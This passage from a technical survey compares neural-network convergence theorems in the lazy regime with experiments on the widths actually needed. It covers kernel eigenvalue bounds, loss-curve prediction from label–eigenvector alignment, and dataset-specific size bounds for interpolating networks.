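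A computer-checked proof is valid at every step, but its inequalities may still be loose. Writing the proof in this form exposed one loose inequality. The standard argument controls the kernel matrix at the start of training by replacing the variance of each neuron pair's contribution with an upper bound of $4n^2$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Zhu estimates the variance at about 20 for 16 inputs, compared with a bound of 1,024, and at about 34 for 32 inputs, compared with a bound of 4,096. For one fixed accuracy, using the estimated variance reduces the width required for this step by a factor of about 45 with 16 inputs and 103 with 32.

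The saving grows with the number of inputs, so part of what looks like a large constant is an unnecessary power of $n$. But the saving would not reduce the number of neurons the full theorem requires, because limiting how far the weights move requires over ten million times as many neurons as this step.

### Training near the parameter-count limit

Experiments show how wide networks need to be in practice, at least on synthetic data. In the experiments mentioned in the first section, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested softplus and ReLU networks, with ten runs of up to 15,000 steps for each combination of width and dimension. They counted a run as successful if the error vector shrank to 0.25% of the label vector's length. The boundary between failure and success followed the curve $md=n$, more closely with 200 examples than with 100. They infer that slightly more than one weight per example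 may be enough for random data.

For 100 examples in 25 dimensions, the observed boundary is at a little over 4 neurons. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorems require about 400 neurons for smooth activations and 6,400 for ReLU, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of examples doubles the width at the observed boundary but multiplies the proved widths by 4 and 16, respectively. They caution that worst-case datasets may behave differently.

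Razborov also measured what happens inside the network. The experiments used random inputs in 100 dimensions, random labels and a ReLU network in which only the hidden layer was trained. The table gives averages over ten runs, except that the second-to-last row averages six runs and the last row reports a single run. Every run in the table succeeded, meaning that the loss fell by a factor of at least $10^{10}$.

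| Neurons | Examples | Weights per example | Smallest kernel eigenvalue, end relative to start | Neuron–example pairs that switched | Distance moved, relative to starting length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.96 | 8% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.73 | 23% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.56 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.36 | 42% | 3.6 |

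The network in the first row is lazy. In the last row, the weights move a distance more than three times their initial length, which is farther than any lazy-regime proof allows. Yet the smallest eigenvalue, which controls the guaranteed speed of training, stays above a third of its initial value. A positive eigenvalue accompanies successful training, as in the proofs, but it can stay positive even when the weights move far from where they started.

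The 1,000-example row shows how loose the proofs' bounds are. To protect the smallest eigenvalue, the ReLU proof of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi requires $\|X\|^2$ times the fraction of neurons that switch to be well below $\lambda_0$. Here the product is about 4 and $\lambda_0$ is at most $\tfrac12$, so the condition fails, but the eigenvalue fell by only 27%. Razborov points to another loose step, which bounds the weights' final distance from their starting point by the length of the path they take.

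Random labels are an easy case. A network with 100 neurons fitted 5,000 examples with random labels. When Razborov put the entire initial error on one example, the same network fitted 1,000 examples in 19 of 20 runs. With 2,000 examples, all ten runs stopped because the error had started to rise, even with a step size ten times smaller. A theorem for arbitrary labels may therefore need more neurons than the parameter-count limit, although these few runs do not show how many more.

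### Tests of the lazy regime

Whether a network trains lazily depends on its step size as well as its width. In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) trained networks of different widths on a two-class version of MNIST. At width 1,024 and a step size of 0.001, the weights drifted about ten times as far as in the other runs and the kernel matrix became much worse conditioned. Halving the step size reduced the final drift from 1.870 to 0.158 and restored the lazy behaviour.

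Their theorem has a condition that can be checked for a particular network. The largest distance the weights may move, multiplied by the greatest rate at which the kernel matrix changes with distance, must be smaller than the matrix's smallest eigenvalue at initialization. If it is, that eigenvalue stays positive and the loss shrinks exponentially, provided the weights stay within the allowed distance. In the first run at width 1,024, they moved farther.

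St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, question the usual division between lazy networks and networks that learn features. In their experiments with wide ReLU networks, the change in each neuron's output becomes negligible as width grows, but the combined change across the last hidden layer does not. This is compatible with the convergence proofs, because if each of $m$ neurons changes by order $1/\sqrt m$, the squared changes add up to a constant. A network can therefore be close to linear in its weights while its hidden layer as a whole changes noticeably.

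Kernel methods and trained networks also differ in how well they predict. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Lee and colleagues in which kernel predictors often outperformed networks of finite width but usually predicted less accurately than conventional convolutional networks. So even if the lazy regime explains why a convolutional network can fit its training data, it may not explain the solution that training finds.

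### Predicting the loss curve from the labels

In the lazy regime, the usual bound on the loss after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta\lambda_{\min})^t$ times the initial loss, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Marreddy and Liu compared this bound with the measured loss of a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 steps of gradient descent. The bound stayed almost flat while the measured loss fell quickly.

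This worst-case bound ignores how the initial error divides among the eigenvectors, which the earlier formula of Arora and colleagues takes into account. For a constant kernel matrix with eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and a vector $r$ of initial errors, that formula becomes

$$L_t=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\,(v_i\cdot r)^2.$$

Marreddy and Liu found that $(v_i\cdot r)^2$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda_i$ in trained and untrained networks, except for the few largest eigenvalues. For the labels themselves, $(v_i\cdot y)^2$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda_i^2$. The slow directions therefore contain little of the error. Substituting the first relation gives

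$$L_t\ \approx\ L_0\,\frac{\sum_i(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

which depends only on the eigenvalues and the initial loss. This formula closely follows the measured curve in that experiment, and it does much better than the older bound on several other image datasets.

The earlier example of two inputs at an angle of 0.01 shows why this helps. The eigenvalues are about 0.998 and 0.0016. If the squared error is split in the same proportion, only 0.16% of it lies in the slow direction, so the loss can fall about 600-fold before the slow rate matters.

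The difference between the two bounds can be even larger with many examples. Suppose the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/i^2$. For a small target loss $\epsilon$, the new bound on the number of steps is of order $1/\epsilon^2$ and the standard one is of order $n^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples and $\epsilon=0.01$, the new bound gives $10^4$ steps and the standard one gives $10^8$.

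Marreddy and Liu explain the pattern in the labels by assuming that similar inputs have similar labels. If the labels of two inputs at a small angle $\theta$ differ by at most order $\theta$, the labels' squared component along the slow eigenvector is at most of order $\theta^2$. The small eigenvalue is of order $\theta$, so this bound agrees with the measured exponent of 2. Near-duplicate images with the same label are therefore much less of a problem than a bound based on $\lambda_{\min}$ suggests.

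The theorem behind the new formula assumes an exponent of 1 for the initial errors. The same reasoning, applied to these errors, would suggest an exponent of 2 again, so it does not explain the measured value. The theorem also requires the proportionality to hold closely for every eigenvector of a single dataset, but the published plots average over 500 batches of 100 images, and the largest eigenvalues do not fit the pattern.

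The new formula does not bring the required width closer to practice either. The convergence speed no longer depends on the smallest eigenvalue, but with $q$ hidden layers the theorem's width still grows as $1/\lambda_{\min}^{6q+4}$, which is a tenth power even for one hidden layer. The theorem also assumes a smooth network, while the experiments use ReLU. Its step sizes are too small to reach the "edge of stability", a regime common with larger steps in which the loss is so sharply curved that gradient descent is on the verge of diverging.

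### Bounds for one dataset

Another approach is to ask how large a network must be to fit a particular set of inputs and labels. Dirksen and colleagues answer this for two-class data with an algorithm that builds an interpolating network with two hidden layers. Their size bounds are for threshold neurons, which output 1 when their input is positive and 0 otherwise.

The first layer consists of random neurons, each dividing the input space along a hyperplane with a random direction and shift. The algorithm keeps adding neurons until, for every pair of a positive and a negative example, at least one neuron is active on the positive example and inactive on the negative one.

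To build the second layer, the algorithm picks a negative example $x_*$ and finds the first-layer neurons that are off on it. The number of these neurons that another input turns on roughly measures that input's distance from $x_*$. The algorithm finds the smallest such number among the positive examples and adds a second-layer neuron that fires only on inputs with a smaller number. This neuron fires on $x_*$, usually on nearby negative examples too, and never on a positive example. The algorithm repeats these steps, each time starting from a negative example that no second-layer neuron fires on yet, until none are left. The network classifies an input as negative if any second-layer neuron fires.

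With enough first-layer neurons and large enough shifts, the region in which a second-layer neuron fires approaches a ball around $x_*$ that extends to the nearest positive example. The size of the network therefore depends on how many balls it takes to cover each class without coming too close to the other. Balls far from the boundary between the classes can be large, and only those near it have to be small. If $N_-$ balls cover the negative class and $N_+$ cover the positive class, the number of neurons is at most of order

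$$N_-+\frac B\delta\log(N_-N_+)+B\omega.$$

Here $B$ is the length of the longest input and $\delta$ is the smallest distance between the centres of balls from opposite classes. The number $\omega$ measures how complex the data are inside a single ball, relative to the ball's distance from the other class. It stays small if, for example, the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

The number of examples, $n$, does not appear in this bound. Adding examples inside the existing balls does not increase it, even if they are near-duplicates of others with the same label. Because of the parameter-count limit, a bound that covers arbitrary labels cannot be independent of $n$. In the worst case, every example needs its own ball, and the number of neurons grows at least in proportion to $n$.

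The algorithm can use many more neurons than it needs, even on easy data. Dirksen and colleagues give an example in which the two classes lie on parallel lines and each point is closer to the other class than to its neighbours on the same line. A single neuron could separate the classes, but the algorithm uses one second-layer neuron for every negative example.

On a synthetic dataset of two interleaved half-circles, the network needed for interpolation stopped growing, but only at around 800,000 examples. On MNIST, the second layer stopped growing for the task of telling 1 from 9. For 1 against 8 it grew almost in proportion to the number of examples, and for most other pairs of digits it did not level off completely either. On CIFAR-10 the second layer was very large relative to the number of images. Dirksen and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be too small to show levelling off,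 that noise may make the classes overlap, or that balls may be the wrong shape for image data.

The algorithm builds the network without gradient descent. It keeps the first layer random and calculates the second directly from the data. The theorem shows that a network of a certain size can fit the data and gives an efficient way to build one, but it does not establish whether gradient descent would succeed at that size. The closest theorem about gradient descent is the margin bound of Ji and Telgarsky, because it also depends on the inputs and labels together, but it requires far larger widths.

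### The case for impractical theorems

Researchers in this area acknowledge the gap between the theorems and practical training. Zhu describes the checked theorem's practical impact as narrow and sees its value in reusable, verified tools. Razborov accepts that criticism of the lazy regime has some merit, but argues that hard mathematical problems are best approached by building tools on simple cases first. Marreddy and Liu add that convergence theory outside the lazy regime is still undeveloped. On this view, the theorems help explain how training works and scales, but are not suitable for choosing a network's width.

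The first half of this defence is fairly strong. The equation for the predictions holds under gradient flow for networks of any width, and the only approximation is treating the kernel matrix as constant. The equation explains why gradient descent is slow to fit different labels on nearby inputs, and why true labels are easier to fit than random ones. It also leads to the formula that tracks the measured loss curves of ordinary image networks, at least for small steps.

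The claim about scaling is much weaker. For the same random inputs and the same kind of network, the width required by the proofs fell from order $n^6$ in 2018 to $\max(n,n^4/d^4)$ in 2022, so the formulas mostly reflect progress in proof techniques. Establishing a scaling law would also require showing that narrower networks fail. In the experiments with random labels, training fails below a width near $n/d$. When the error is concentrated on one example, training already fails at larger widths, and measuring how that threshold changes with $n$ and $d$ would directly test the bounds for arbitrary labels.

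Razborov also considers that this line of research could become obsolete. That could happen if some property of real labels explains both why networks predict well on new inputs and why training converges. The alignment between labels and eigenvectors is a candidate. Marreddy and Liu use it to explain fast training and tighten a bound on the error on new inputs, but both results require very wide networks.
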